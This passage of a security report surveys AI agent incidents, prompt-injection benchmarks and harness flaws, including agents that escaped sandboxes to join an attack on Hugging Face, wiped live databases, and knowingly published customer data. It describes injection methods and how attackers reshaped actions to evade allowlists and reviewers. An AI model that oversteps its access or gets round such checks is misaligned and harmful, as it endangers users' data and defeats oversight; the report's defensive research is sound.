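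Further experiments suggest that agents often failed to recognize the danger. In the replications where the models did worst, they caused harm in 85 to 98 percent of sessions. When a note after each tool output named the hazard and its consequence, the rate fell to 62 percent or less, and to 1 session in 40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Repeating the rule in the user's message left the rate at 67 to 80 percent. But somebody has to know about the hazard in advance to write such a note, and a developer who knew that the tests would wipe the live database could give them a different database instead.

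Checks outside the model can stop harmful actions that the model misses. In one replication, a tool's description changed after the user had approved it. Harm followed in 15 of 16 sessions when the approval was tied to the tool's name, and in none of 16 when the harness checked at each call that the description had not changed. Limits on tools, such as allowlists and spending caps, were easier to get around. With these limits, the models caused harm in 2 to 5 percent of sessions, but the rate rose to between 10 and 43 percent when the researchers changed the form of the harmful action to avoid the check. This is a small-scale example of displacement, which a test against only the original attack would have missed.

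The most widely covered incident in the catalogue had no outside attacker either. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents in sandboxes intended to isolate them. One agent opened a message board, about 1,200 used it, and 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wang and colleagues rebuilt the first step with 70 agents, half of which lacked a key they needed. Of those 35, 11 asked for their key on a message board when the configuration listed one, but none of the 70 agents posted when the same line listed a read-only server instead. In a separate run with a written rule against messaging, 39 of 50 agents without a key posted anyway, although the prompt also included a sentence about scoring that was not in the original reports. As with Replit, the agents had access to something they should not have had, and a written rule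 was a poor substitute for removing that access.

### The Agent Incident Registry: harm and demonstrations

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) draws on 17 kinds of source, including vulnerability notices, press reports and legal records. After merging duplicates, it contains 487 records of events disclosed from 2022 to early September 2026, each with a source and a supporting quotation. The registry separates realized harm from demonstrations. It counts the Replit deletion as realized harm, but not EchoLeak, an attack in which a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, because nobody has documented a customer loss.

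| How the event came to light | Records | With realized harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Safety failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Responsible disclosure of a flaw | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |
| Total | 487 | 184 |

Kumar and colleagues warn that the registry cannot provide failure rates, because it has no count of the agents in use and depends on who chooses to publish. It therefore does not show that 38 percent of agent failures cause harm. In 336 of the records, a generative AI system took the action itself, and 81 of those (24 percent) involved realized harm. One independent research site supplied 75 of the 336 records, none with realized harm. Without that site the share is 31 percent, and without the ten largest sources it is 40 percent. A prolific researcher can therefore make agents look less harmful by publishing more demonstrations.

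The registry also can't show which controls work, because the sources for 390 of the 487 records give no outcome for any control. People seldom write up an attack that a control stopped. The team's employer sells agent-security products, which the paper declares as a conflict of interest.

The registry and ROGUE-AI differ on how often attackers cause the harm. Of the registry's 81 realized cases in which a generative system acted, 44 were attacks in the wild and 34 were safety failures without an attacker. In ROGUE-AI, attackers account for only 10 of 72 incidents. Much of the difference probably comes from who counts as an attacker. ROGUE-AI excludes malicious owners, such as a criminal who uses an agent to break into other people's systems, while the registry has a category for misuse. ROGUE-AI also puts ten attack campaigns from threat reports in a separate group, but adding them would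 bring attackers to only 20 of 82.

ROGUE-AI's narrower definition is often more useful to someone running an agent, because a criminal's misuse of a different agent is not a fault in their own. But ROGUE-AI's finding that most harm has no attacker applies only to agents whose owners mean well.

### Why the records point to different layers

| Record | What gets in | What stands out | What it can miss |
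|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw advisories | Flaws in OpenClaw that its maintainers accept | Harness code | Victims, and flaws in other people's skills |
| ROGUE-AI, demonstrations | Attacks that researchers showed on real products | Prompt injection | How often anyone uses these attacks |
| ROGUE-AI, harm in the wild | Reported harm from an agent's own action | Wrong targets and unchecked authority | Infrastructure failures and malicious owners |
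| Agent Incident Registry | Public disclosures with a supporting source | Attacks and accidents, in similar numbers | Agents that worked, and controls that held |

Researchers look for attacks they can demonstrate, and a new way to hijack a well-known product gets more attention than a badly separated test database. Advisories tend to cover flaws that a maintainer can fix in code. A project cannot patch a customer's mistake of giving an agent the wrong credentials, so such mistakes are much more likely to surface in news stories after something goes wrong. The results in the table are therefore compatible, since OpenClaw's harness can have hundreds of real flaws even if most people who have lost data to an agent lost it in some other way.

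Other catalogues show how much the number of incidents depends on the criteria for inclusion. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) collected 695 incidents but required an actual failure or harm that arose between an agent and the people using or encountering it, so most laboratory demonstrations would not qualify. METR, which evaluates AI models, lists only 44 in its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* because it includes only cases where agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. ROGUE-AI and the registry both include the Replit deletion and EchoLeak, so any agreement between them comes partly from counting the same events.

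The bicycle shop has good reason to update its harness promptly because of the advisories, and to limit what the agent can delete or send because of the real-world incidents. Few known losses involved injection, but that is weaker evidence because a successful injection can be hard to notice.

### What undisclosed attacks could change

Data loss was the most common harm among ROGUE-AI's incidents in the wild, with 32 of 72 cases, while data disclosure accounted for only 10. In the researchers' demonstrations, however, 44 of 89 attacks disclosed data. Disclosure may be undercounted in the wild because victims are more likely to miss it. A company usually notices when its database disappears, but it may never learn that an agent copied a customer's details into an outgoing message.

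Criminals are trying to manipulate AI agents. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency payments. The next month, Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, described criminals developing tools for this kind of attack. Neither report establishes how many agents have obeyed such instructions, and an agent's owner might assume an unexpected payment was the agent's mistake.

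ROGUE-AI lists 62 incidents without an attacker and two prompt injections in the wild. For the true numbers to be equal, an accident would have to be about 31 times as likely as a successful injection to become public. A gap that large is possible if most injections steal data quietly, but many accidents also stay out of the news. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Hasan and Biswas that found 547 operational safety failures in GitHub issues about coding tools, far more than the 62 incidents in ROGUE-AI. Undisclosed attacks could easily make injection account for much more of the harm, but they would have to far outnumber undisclosed accidents to make it the main cause.

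They could also raise the harness's share. The attackers who probed the decoy gateway targeted the harness itself, and ROGUE-AI counts only harm caused by an agent's own action. If someone used a gateway flaw to steal stored credentials, the agent might do nothing unusual, and the theft would not qualify for the catalogue even if the victim reported it.

AI companies and harness makers have some of the logs that could narrow this uncertainty. After the Hugging Face attack, METR called on AI companies to track such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) explains that public reports leave out sensitive evidence such as an agent's browser history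 and its chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a task. Without that evidence, a company that discovers a leak of customer data may be unable to tell whether an injected instruction, a bad extension or its own settings caused it.

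## How much depends on the model and how much on the harness?

Incident reports rarely show whether a safer model or a stricter harness would have prevented the harm. Experiments provide better evidence, because researchers can run the same attacks against several models in one harness, or against one model in several harnesses. The choice of model usually makes the larger difference, but moving a model to another harness can quadruple its failure rate, and some harness faults let an attack through with any model.

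### HarnessRisk: 14 combinations of model and harness

*HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in three open-source harnesses: OpenClaw, Nanobot and Hermes. Four models ran in all three, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 ran only in OpenClaw, for a total of 14 combinations.

The benchmark has 128 cases covering six phases of an agent's work. In each case, the owner gives the agent an ordinary task over three messages, and something the agent reads along the way contains an attacker's instruction.

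| Phase | What the agent is doing | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Harness configuration | Setting up connections, credentials and policies | 22 |
| Capability extension | Installing and updating skills and plugins | 22 |
| Runtime operation | Reading mail, web pages and tool output | 21 |
| State persistence | Saving memories, preferences and policies | 21 |
| Action control | Making payments, deletions and other high-impact changes | 21 |
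| Incident recovery | Investigating and repairing a compromise | 21 |

In one configuration case, the agent has to set up a search index and summarize three policy topics. A file supplied with the task contains instructions to store an access token in plain text and share the index with the whole workspace. The agent can complete the task without doing either, so the researchers could score the task and the attack separately.

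Each combination ran every case three times, in a fresh environment with simulated services. GPT-5.4 then judged each run from the transcript and the changes the agent made. In a sample of 360 runs, its verdict on whether the attack succeeded matched an automatic check 89.7 percent of the time.

Attack success rates ranged from 12.6 to 80.9 percent. The table shows the four models that ran in every harness. In OpenClaw, attacks succeeded 75.6 percent of the time against GPT-5.5 and 47.7 percent of the time against Claude Opus 4.7.

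| Attack success (%) | OpenClaw | Nanobot | Hermes | Model mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9 | 55.2 | 65.6 | 67.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0 | 37.3 | 65.4 | 52.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7 | 12.6 | 23.8 | 30.4 |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.2 | 26.8 | 14.8 | 24.3 |
| Harness mean | 55.2 | 33.0 | 42.4 | 43.5 |

The agents completed the owner's task in 75.0 to 97.6 percent of runs, often while also doing what the attacker wanted. In OpenClaw, 59 percent of runs were both useful and unsafe. An owner who checks only that the work got done would not notice the unsafe behavior.

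Configuration was the most vulnerable phase in all three harnesses. Bai and colleagues suggest this is because the user has asked for the settings to change, and the attacker only has to alter one value in an otherwise legitimate edit.

The models also often identified a risk and went ahead anyway. GLM-5.2 in OpenClaw explicitly identified a risk in 92.2 percent of its runs, yet the attack succeeded in 54.7 percent. Since these add up to 146.9 percent, both must have happened in at least 46.9 percent of runs. For MiniMax M3 in OpenClaw, the same calculation gives at least 29.1 percent. The labels don't record the order of events, so some agents may have noticed the problem only after the damage. But in the recovery cases, agents frequently identified an unsafe token or extension and then left it in place.

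### Splitting the variance

GLM-5.2's fall from 54.7 percent in OpenClaw to 12.6 percent in Nanobot makes the harness look decisive. Across all 12 results in the table, however, the model accounts for about two thirds of the variation. A two-way split of the variance shows this in four steps, using unrounded means:

1. For the models, take each model's mean, subtract the overall mean of 43.5, and square the result. The four squares add up to 1,181. Each model has three results, so multiply by 3 to get 3,544.
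2. For the harnesses, do the same with the three harness means. The squares add up to 249, and each harness has four results, so multiply by 4 to get 995.
3. For the total, subtract 43.5 from each of the 12 results, square the differences and add them up, which gives 5,372.
4. The remainder is the interaction: 5,372 − 3,544 − 995 = 833.

The model accounts for 66 percent of the total, the harness for 19 percent and the interaction for 16 percent (the shares add up to 101 percent because of rounding).

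The interaction measures how far particular pairings depart from what the averages predict. GLM-5.2 is 13.2 points safer than average and OpenClaw is 11.7 points less safe, so the predicted figure for the pair is about 42 percent. The actual figure was 54.7 percent, which means GLM-5.2 did worse in OpenClaw than predicted. The safest model also varies by harness, with GLM-5.2 safest in Nanobot and MiniMax M3 safest in the other two.

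These shares depend heavily on which models are in the table. Without Kimi K2.6, the model's share falls to 46 percent, with 24 percent for the harness and 30 percent for the interaction. The harness figure may also partly reflect the test settings, because the researchers ran OpenClaw at its lowest thinking setting and left other model settings at the providers' defaults. Each harness also came with its own prompts and tools, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of any one feature. Random variation between repeat runs would explain only about 3 percent of the interaction.

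A component's share of the variance also doesn't measure how responsible it is for successful attacks. If all three harnesses lacked the same protection, that gap would not add to the differences between them, even if the protection could have stopped every attack.

The split is also unstable in a larger benchmark. *V³AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 212 risky tasks and used programs to check whether harm had occurred. It scored an agent only on tasks whose harmless version the agent could complete every time, so that incompetence was not counted as safety. For the seven models that ran in all five harnesses, the same calculation attributes about 92 percent to the model, 1 percent to the harness and 6 percent to the interaction. With only the four newest models, the split is 52, 17 and 31 percent.

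The three older models had high failure rates in every harness, so the choice of harness could make little difference. Feng and colleagues likewise conclude that this choice matters more for stronger models. Much of the change comes from GLM-5.3, which caused harm on 28.4 percent of tasks in Mini-SWE-agent, a very simple harness, and 77.0 percent in OpenAI's Codex.

Feng and colleagues also switched off the permission checks in Claude Code, and the approvals and built-in sandbox in Codex. Their results therefore compare the harnesses' prompts, tools and context handling, and give little evidence of how much harm the strictest settings could prevent.

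### How a harness changes what a model does

Some of the difference comes from the harness's instructions to the model. Codex's system prompt urges the model to keep going until it has solved the problem. In one of Feng and colleagues' runs, a user told Kimi-K3 to make internal support files downloadable without a login. In its reasoning, the model noted that this would expose customer data and considered pausing. It then cited Codex's no-approval setting and the instruction to work autonomously, and published the files. In another run with the same harness, Kimi-K3 stopped after concluding that the instruction did not override safety.

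Security also depends on when the harness involves the model. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) ran the same model on identical projects in Claude Code and Copilot CLI. Claude Code has a checkpoint before a command runs, which gives the model a chance to stop a suspicious command. Copilot CLI runs the command and then reports, but its system prompt puts more emphasis on security. Each harness stopped an attack that succeeded in the other, so neither was safer overall.

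*HarnessSafe* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied attacks that stay in an agent's memory, skills or files until a later, innocent task triggers them. It scored each combination of model and harness from 0 to 100, with more points for stopping an attack earlier. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 62.3 in Codex and 39.4 in Claude Code. Six models tested in Claude Code scored between 22.7 and 58.7. Zhang and colleagues argue that a safety claim only makes sense for a model and harness together.

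HarnessSafe measured the 22.9-point gap between harnesses on only one model, and the gap may have a technical cause. Feng and colleagues did not test GPT models in Claude Code because it drops their hidden reasoning whenever it replays the conversation, so the model continues without it at each step. If that also happened in the HarnessSafe test, part of the gap reflects poor compatibility between two companies' products, though the problem would still affect anyone who used them together.

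A harness can also weaken a model's refusals. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) tested harmful user requests, with an attacker adapting the wording. GPT-5.5 complied with 2 percent of the requests on its own, but with 38 to 60 percent inside five harnesses for scientific work. The paper tested misuse rather than prompt injection, but its results are a good reason not to assume that a lab's test results for a bare model will hold for the finished agent.

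### The Trajectory Labs test

In July 2026 Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, compared agents with and without an automatic reviewer in the harness. Anthropic commissioned the test and reported it, along with an experiment on human approvals, in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In auto mode, Claude Code scans incoming content for injected instructions and sends each proposed action to a classifier, which can block it. Codex has a similar mode called Auto-review.

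Trajectory Labs ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each, for 720 attempts per model. In real use, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as financial fraud or theft of sensitive data.

| Model and harness | Attack success without review | With review |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

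The reviewer's value depended heavily on the model. For GPT-5.6 Sol, these rates correspond to 137 successful attempts without the reviewer and 42 with it, a reduction of about 70 percent. For the Claude models, 0.09 percent is about 2 attempts in 2,160, which left the reviewer almost nothing to stop.

The comparison between companies is less informative because each company's models ran only in that company's harness, so the test can't separate the effect of Claude from that of Claude Code. Anthropic says the results mainly measure the underlying models, because both harnesses used a browser tool built by Trajectory Labs and lacked the protections in their makers' own browser tools. Anthropic also paid for the test, and its own products did better, though it did not see the scenarios beforehand, which limited its ability to tune its products to them. OpenAI had updated Auto-review by the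 time Anthropic published the results.

Trajectory Labs had optimized the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and did not adapt them to the models in the test, though a determined attacker would. A score of zero also leaves some uncertainty. If 720 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.4 percent (at 95 percent confidence). But these attempts were repeats of 72 scenarios, so they were not fully independent. If 72 independent scenarios all fail, up to about 4 percent of similar scenarios could still succeed.

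Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, welcomed auto mode as an improvement on constant approval requests but asked for more independent confirmation. Later that month, Willison reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack that, by Rehberger's account, succeeded against auto mode 80 percent of the time. The attack misled the agent about its environment rather than relying on hidden instructions, so it does not contradict the injection results. In a few runs, auto mode let the malicious program start and then blocked Claude's attempt to shut it down.

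### Recurring faults in the harness

The automatic reviewer is a classifier and can be wrong. Other harness controls are ordinary code that can in principle apply a rule every time, but the same few mistakes keep undermining them.

A harness may decide whether to allow a command by checking its text. OpenClaw compared the wording of each command with a list of approved commands, but the software that ran the command could interpret the same words differently. In February 2026 the project fixed three ways around this check as separate bugs, but Suwansathit and colleagues trace all three to the same assumption. They recommend working out what a command will do and refusing any command that the check can't interpret reliably.

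Harnesses also enforce rules separately at each call, with no single check that every request has to pass. One part of OpenClaw accepted a connection address from the agent without checking it. Another part let anyone who could run commands also change which commands needed approval. Neither flaw had the highest severity rating, but together they gave an attacker a path to full control of the user's machine. OpenClaw has fixed both. The harness also passed settings to the sandbox's container software without checking whether they would remove the isolation. The fix for this added 691 lines of code and removed 6, which suggests how much checking had been missing.

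A third mistake is to load a project's settings before the user has agreed to trust the project. Claude Code had this flaw. A project's settings could change where Claude Code sent its model requests, and Claude Code applied those settings and began sending requests before it showed the trust prompt. A malicious project could therefore obtain the user's API key, the credential for their paid access to the model. Version 2.0.65 fixed the flaw, according to *CVE-2026-21852 Detail* in NVD, the US government's vulnerability database. GitLab's *CVE-2026-21852* (2026) dates the advisory to 21 January 2026. Users with automatic updates had already received the fix by then.

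A better model would not have helped, because the key could be leaked before the model had answered anything. *A Blind Trust, the Bloody Thrust* (2026) also found that the choice of model had little or no effect when an attacker controlled a hook, a command that the harness runs automatically at set points in its work. In that experiment, changing the model made no difference to the attack success rate in Codex, and the standard deviation across models was at most 2.5 percentage points in OpenClaw and Claude Code.

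### What operating-system protections would have contained

Operating systems have long had to run untrusted programs. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* that agents need the same kind of security. In their comparison, the model is an untrusted user and the harness is the kernel, the core of an operating system that controls access to everything else. Tools correspond to programs' requests to the kernel, skills to programs, and the model's context to memory. A kernel has to enforce its rules even when someone has tricked the user, so a harness should do the same when someone has tricked the model.

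The Claude Code flaw shows which of these protections would have mattered.

| Protection | What it does | Effect on the Claude Code flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Network filtering | Allows connections only to approved addresses | Blocks the leak, provided a project cannot edit the list |
| Privilege separation | Keeps secrets away from the part that reads untrusted input | Blocks the leak if a separate program holds the key and sends it only to the lab |
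| File sandbox | Limits which folders a program can reach | No effect, because the harness already had the key |
| Protected logs | Keep a record that programs cannot alter | Help to trace the leak afterwards |

This kind of privilege separation is practical. Feng and colleagues used it in their experiments, where a program outside the container held the keys and passed requests to the model.

Pirch and colleagues tried 16 attacks on four agents, using an open-weight Qwen model. All 16 worked on OpenClaw, which does not use a sandbox by default. Seven worked on IronClaw, a security-focused alternative, although four others did not apply because it lacked the relevant features. A sandbox should stop five of the 16 attacks. None of these five worked on Nanobot with its sandbox on, and only one worked on each of IronClaw and NemoClaw (a version of OpenClaw inside a protective container). NemoClaw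 was the only agent whose network filter stopped it from fetching an arbitrary web page.

But none of the four agents prevented one user from extracting another's data or making the agent send unwanted messages to other people. All four mix material from different sources in one context. An operating system avoids this by giving each program its own memory. Pirch and colleagues think agents could do something similar by giving each tool only the information it needs, but they found no agent that did so.

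The researchers then repeated the attacks with other models and concluded that the model made little difference to many of them. But their OpenClaw results suggest that a better model can help more than this implies. With GPT-5.5, only 5 of the 16 attacks worked. The 11 failures included all five attacks that a sandbox should have stopped, which the model resisted. On IronClaw, the number of successful attacks fell only from seven to six. However, the researchers did little to adapt the attacks to GPT-5.5, so a persistent attacker might get more of them to work.

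### Better models or enforced limits?

One view is that better models will make the harness less important. *Trojan Horse* (2026), a study of malicious code repositories, found that changing the model moved the average attack success rate by 22 to 31 percentage points, while changing the harness moved it by at most 9.1. The paper advises developers to choose a model for its safety before choosing a harness for its tools. Models can also improve quickly. In Feng and colleagues' tests in Claude Code, the harm rate fell from 52.8 percent with Claude Opus 4.6 to 20.9 percent with Opus 4.8. However, in *Trojan Horse*, the larger DeepSeek V4-Pro was no safer than V4-Flash.

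*EvoSafeHarness* (2026) argues that strict limits add little security to a model that already resists most attacks and make the agent much less useful, although a weaker model may need them. The Trajectory Labs results fit this argument, since the reviewer stopped many attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol and almost none on the Claude models.

The opposing view is that only enforced limits are reliable. Willison recommends running unattended agents in a sandbox, with restricted network access and no access to valuable credentials. Even a very low success rate can be too high when an attacker can easily try again, as with a support mailbox that anyone can write to. At 0.09 percent per attempt, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has about a 60 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

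Enforced limits fail too, as OpenClaw's long list of harness advisories shows. They also work poorly when a harmful action looks like a permitted one, such as a leak in one of the bicycle shop's email replies. The same problem arises in HarnessRisk's configuration attacks, where the user had authorized the edit and only the value was wrong. A rule could forbid storing tokens in plain text, but nobody can list every bad value in advance. In these cases the model's judgment may be the only safeguard.

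The case for enforced limits is even stronger where a single failure would be serious. A better model makes harmful actions less frequent, but it doesn't reduce what an agent can do once an attack works, and it has no effect on flaws like the one in Claude Code. Falling attack rates can't show that limits are unnecessary if the tests were run with those limits switched off, as Feng and colleagues' tests were. The shop should limit the agent's access even if the model resists injection.

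## How much depends on settings and stored credentials?

The bicycle shop's administrator limits the agent's access through its settings and stored credentials. When an agent does damage with access it never needed, the cause may be any of three faults. People tend to call them all user error, but the user is not always responsible.

| Fault | Example at the shop | Who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe default | The harness arrives with its sandbox off, and nobody turns it on | Harness maker |
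| Weakened setting | The harness asks before sending mail, and the administrator switches that off | Administrator |
| Excessive credential | The mail tool gets a key to the whole mailbox when it needs one conversation | Extension author if the tool accepts nothing narrower, otherwise the administrator |

Security statistics rarely separate these faults. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) sorted reported OpenClaw problems by a standard list of software weaknesses. Access problems made up 35.3 percent, about twice the share for injection (16.7 percent). But the access group combines permissive defaults, weak authentication and agents that exceed their permissions. One user who had connected OpenClaw to Discord and Telegram complained that it was sending messages on Discord and Instagram without permission. The cause could have been a default, a forgotten setting or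 a login with too much access.

### Unsafe defaults

OpenClaw's documentation page *Sandboxing* says the agent's tools run directly on the user's machine unless someone turns on the optional sandbox. In the standard sandbox, the tools have no network connection and can't see the agent's usual workspace. The sandbox also needs extra software, and the agent can't install packages until someone loosens the network rule. These obstacles probably explain why the sandbox is off by default, since a new user wants the agent to work on the first try.

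The project kept to this approach in version 2.0, released in August 2026. According to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Register, the release added a sandbox for untrusted code but left it off by default. It also added a protected credential store but did not encrypt the credentials on disk.

Larger companies have shipped unsafe defaults too. Many software projects run a coding agent automatically whenever someone opens an issue, which is a bug report or request that on a public project anyone can write. At the Black Hat conference in August 2026, researchers from Novee presented attacks on agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, all of which began with a single issue. Underhill (2026), in *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents*, described what failed in each:

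- Text in an issue could make Claude Code run an attacker's code on the build machine and expose credentials for GitHub and Anthropic's API. Anthropic released several patches.
- Gemini CLI's limits on commands and its isolation from the rest of the build system did not hold. Google rated the flaw 10 out of 10 for severity and changed what the tool trusts when no person is present.
- Codex read an instruction file that an earlier stage of the same job could rewrite, so an attacker's text could carry over from one stage to the next. OpenAI separated the stages in its own project and now documents the file as untrusted.

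These were demonstrations, so they don't show that anyone lost data. But Novee found the flaws in the vendors' own repositories, running their default configurations. If the company that wrote a harness didn't notice that its default was unsafe, a customer was unlikely to.

One vendor can also undo another's safeguard. NemoClaw, Nvidia's containerized OpenClaw, can use Ollama, a program for running models locally. ClawBeat's *Finding Nemo(Claw)* (2026) summarizes a finding that NemoClaw set Ollama to accept connections from outside the machine without a login. The same setting disabled Ollama's check that keeps web pages from reaching it. By late August, a fix was available for macOS and Linux but not for Windows. People who chose NemoClaw for its extra protection would have had no reason to look for this problem.

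### OpenClaw instances open to the internet

Several companies have scanned the internet for OpenClaw control panels. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* gave the first widely cited count. Soon afterwards, Cruz's *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* reported daily scans by the security company Bitsight, and SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* described a third effort. CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) compared later figures, and Sabin's *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (2026) reported the most recent figure.

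| Scanner | Date (2026) | Exposed instances | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | 31 January | 21,639 | Control panels |
| Bitsight | 27 January to 8 February | More than 30,000 | Distinct instances over repeated daily scans |
| SecurityScorecard | Early February | 40,214 | Instances at 28,663 internet addresses |
| SecurityScorecard | Later in February | 135,000 | The peak figure |
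| Censys | 31 March | 63,070 | Instances that responded to the scan |
| Censys | July | More than 54,000 | Control panels |

CyberDesserts calculates a fall of about 53 percent between February and the end of March, but it compares SecurityScorecard's number with one from Censys. Censys's own figures nearly tripled between January and March, then fell by about 14 percent by July, though they may not all count exactly the same thing. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying agents, cites more than 500,000 for late March, about eight times the Censys count. Without knowing how many people run OpenClaw, it is impossible to say whether the average user became more careful.

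An instance can also be visible online without being open to attack. Censys found that most of the panels in its January scan still required a token, which works like a password. SecurityScorecard put the vulnerable share at 35.4 percent, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* attributed a figure of 63 percent to the same company. SecurityScorecard also linked 549 instances, 1.4 percent of the total, to earlier breach activity, though the link does not show that OpenClaw caused those breaches.

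The sources disagree about who was responsible for the exposure. SecurityScorecard blamed the default settings, and Techzine repeated its claim that OpenClaw automatically listens on every network, including the public internet. Censys wrote that OpenClaw listens only on the local machine by default. *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)* (2026), a code audit that defends much of OpenClaw's design, found that the default depends on how people install it. The ordinary installation listens only on the local machine, but the supplied setup for Docker, a common tool for running software in containers, listens on the network because containers need that to communicate.

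According to the audit, current versions will not start in network mode without a password or token. But 78 percent of the instances SecurityScorecard found were running versions from before the project was renamed OpenClaw, and Cruz notes that those versions could run without authentication.

Cruz also describes how users of the ordinary installation end up exposed. They want to reach their agent from anywhere, so they rent a server and set OpenClaw to listen on all networks. The browser connection then fails a security check, and the error message names the setting that turns the check off. Some users instead place a relay in front of OpenClaw, which makes every visitor look local. OpenClaw still required a password or token from remote visitors, but it accepted a single letter. The documentation recommends a safer encrypted connection, which takes more work.

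These users did weaken a safe default, though the software displayed instructions for doing so. There seems to be no count of how many instances were exposed this way and how many through the Docker setup. *ASTELD* attributes the exposure to Docker misconfiguration, cloud deployment or explicit user choice. The Docker category could include people who ran the project's own Docker file unchanged.

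### Settings that users weaken

The best figures on weakened settings come from Claude Code. By default, it used to ask before running most shell commands, which are text instructions to the operating system. Users can write allow-rules that let it run certain commands without asking. Anthropic reported that in June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written at least one such rule by hand.

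A narrow rule, such as one that lets the agent run a project's tests, can be sensible. But Anthropic says 5 percent had allowed every shell command, and another 43 percent had allowed an interpreter such as Python. An interpreter runs any program it is given, so approving it by name amounts to approving any code. If the shop's administrator allowed Python so that the agent could add up invoices, the same rule would let the agent delete them.

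Anthropic's wording does not make clear whether the 5 and 43 percent are shares of all active users or only of those who had written any rule. In the first case, 48 percent of active users had in effect allowed everything. That would be 97 percent of those who had written a rule, which seems high. In the second case, the figure is about 24 percent of active users.

Some users go further and turn off permission checks, which were bypassed from the start in a quarter of interactive sessions. Anthropic also found that 62 percent of users had either used the bypass or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. That figure is hard to interpret because it groups users who took the drastic step of bypassing the checks with users who may have clicked "don't ask again" only once.

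These numbers don't measure harm. A developer who bypasses the checks inside a disposable container with no valuable credentials may be safer than one who approves each command on a work laptop. Anthropic did not report how many of the bypassed sessions ran in such containers. It also published the figures to support its switch to auto mode. Still, so many users had loosened the checks that approval fatigue is a likelier explanation than individual carelessness.

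Anthropic's response shows that a harness maker can limit the effect of a weakened setting. Auto mode ignores allow-rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code but still applies narrower ones. The broad rules stay in the settings file and take effect again when the user leaves auto mode. Anthropic left existing choices in place when it changed the default in August 2026, so people who had chosen bypass mode as their default kept it unless they agreed to switch. The new default therefore mainly helps people who had never chosen a mode, and may not reach many of those taking the largest risks.

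### Credentials that open too much

A harness with perfect settings can still hold credentials that give it far more access than its task requires. Ordinary API keys and access tokens are bearer credentials, which work for anyone who has a copy. A static key also stays valid until someone cancels it. OAuth, the system behind most "allow this app to access your account" screens, issues tokens that a service can limit to certain actions and set to expire.

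*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers in which 88 percent needed credentials. Fifty-three percent used static API keys or personal access tokens, and only 8.5 percent used OAuth. The analysis counted servers rather than users, so an abandoned project counts as much as a popular one. The figures still suggest that an administrator who wants a limited, expiring token often can't have one.

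People also publish their keys by accident. Ganesan cites a survey of public code on GitHub that found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files, of which 2,117 (about 9 percent) were valid. Uploading a key is the user's mistake, but a server that expects a permanent key in a settings file makes that mistake easy to make. Neither study measured how much access each key gave, so the share of agents with excessive access is unknown.

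Keys on a developer's machine are exposed to every program that runs there. In a 2025 attack, malicious versions of Nx, whose project also makes the Nx Console extension, collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 machines. The malware used AI tools already installed on those machines to search for secrets.

n8n, a platform that connects AI models to services such as Slack and Google Drive, stores the credentials for each connection in one place. *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Censys found 113,926 n8n servers on the public internet in July 2026, more than twice the number for OpenClaw. Of those whose version Censys could read, 76 percent ran a release with at least one critical flaw. The median server was about four months out of date. Running outdated software is a failure of upkeep, but the stored credentials make it much more serious, because a break-in at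 one server can give an attacker access to every service connected to it.

Some MCP servers require no credentials. Backlist's *Censys found 12,520 exposed MCP servers* (2026) reports a Censys count of servers that anyone on the internet could connect to. The damage a stranger could do would depend on the tools each server offers.

### The Salesloft Drift breach

Drift is an AI chat agent sold by Salesloft, a maker of sales software. Businesses connected it to their systems, including Salesforce, where many companies keep customer records. Each connection gave Drift an OAuth token, and in 2025 attackers stole and used those tokens.

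1. Between March and June 2025, the attackers had access to Salesloft's GitHub account. They downloaded code, added a guest user and set up automated workflows, according to a company statement in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*. They also explored the Salesloft and Drift systems.
2. They then entered Drift's Amazon cloud environment and took the tokens for its customers' connections.
3. From 8 to 18 August, they used the tokens to export large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce accounts.
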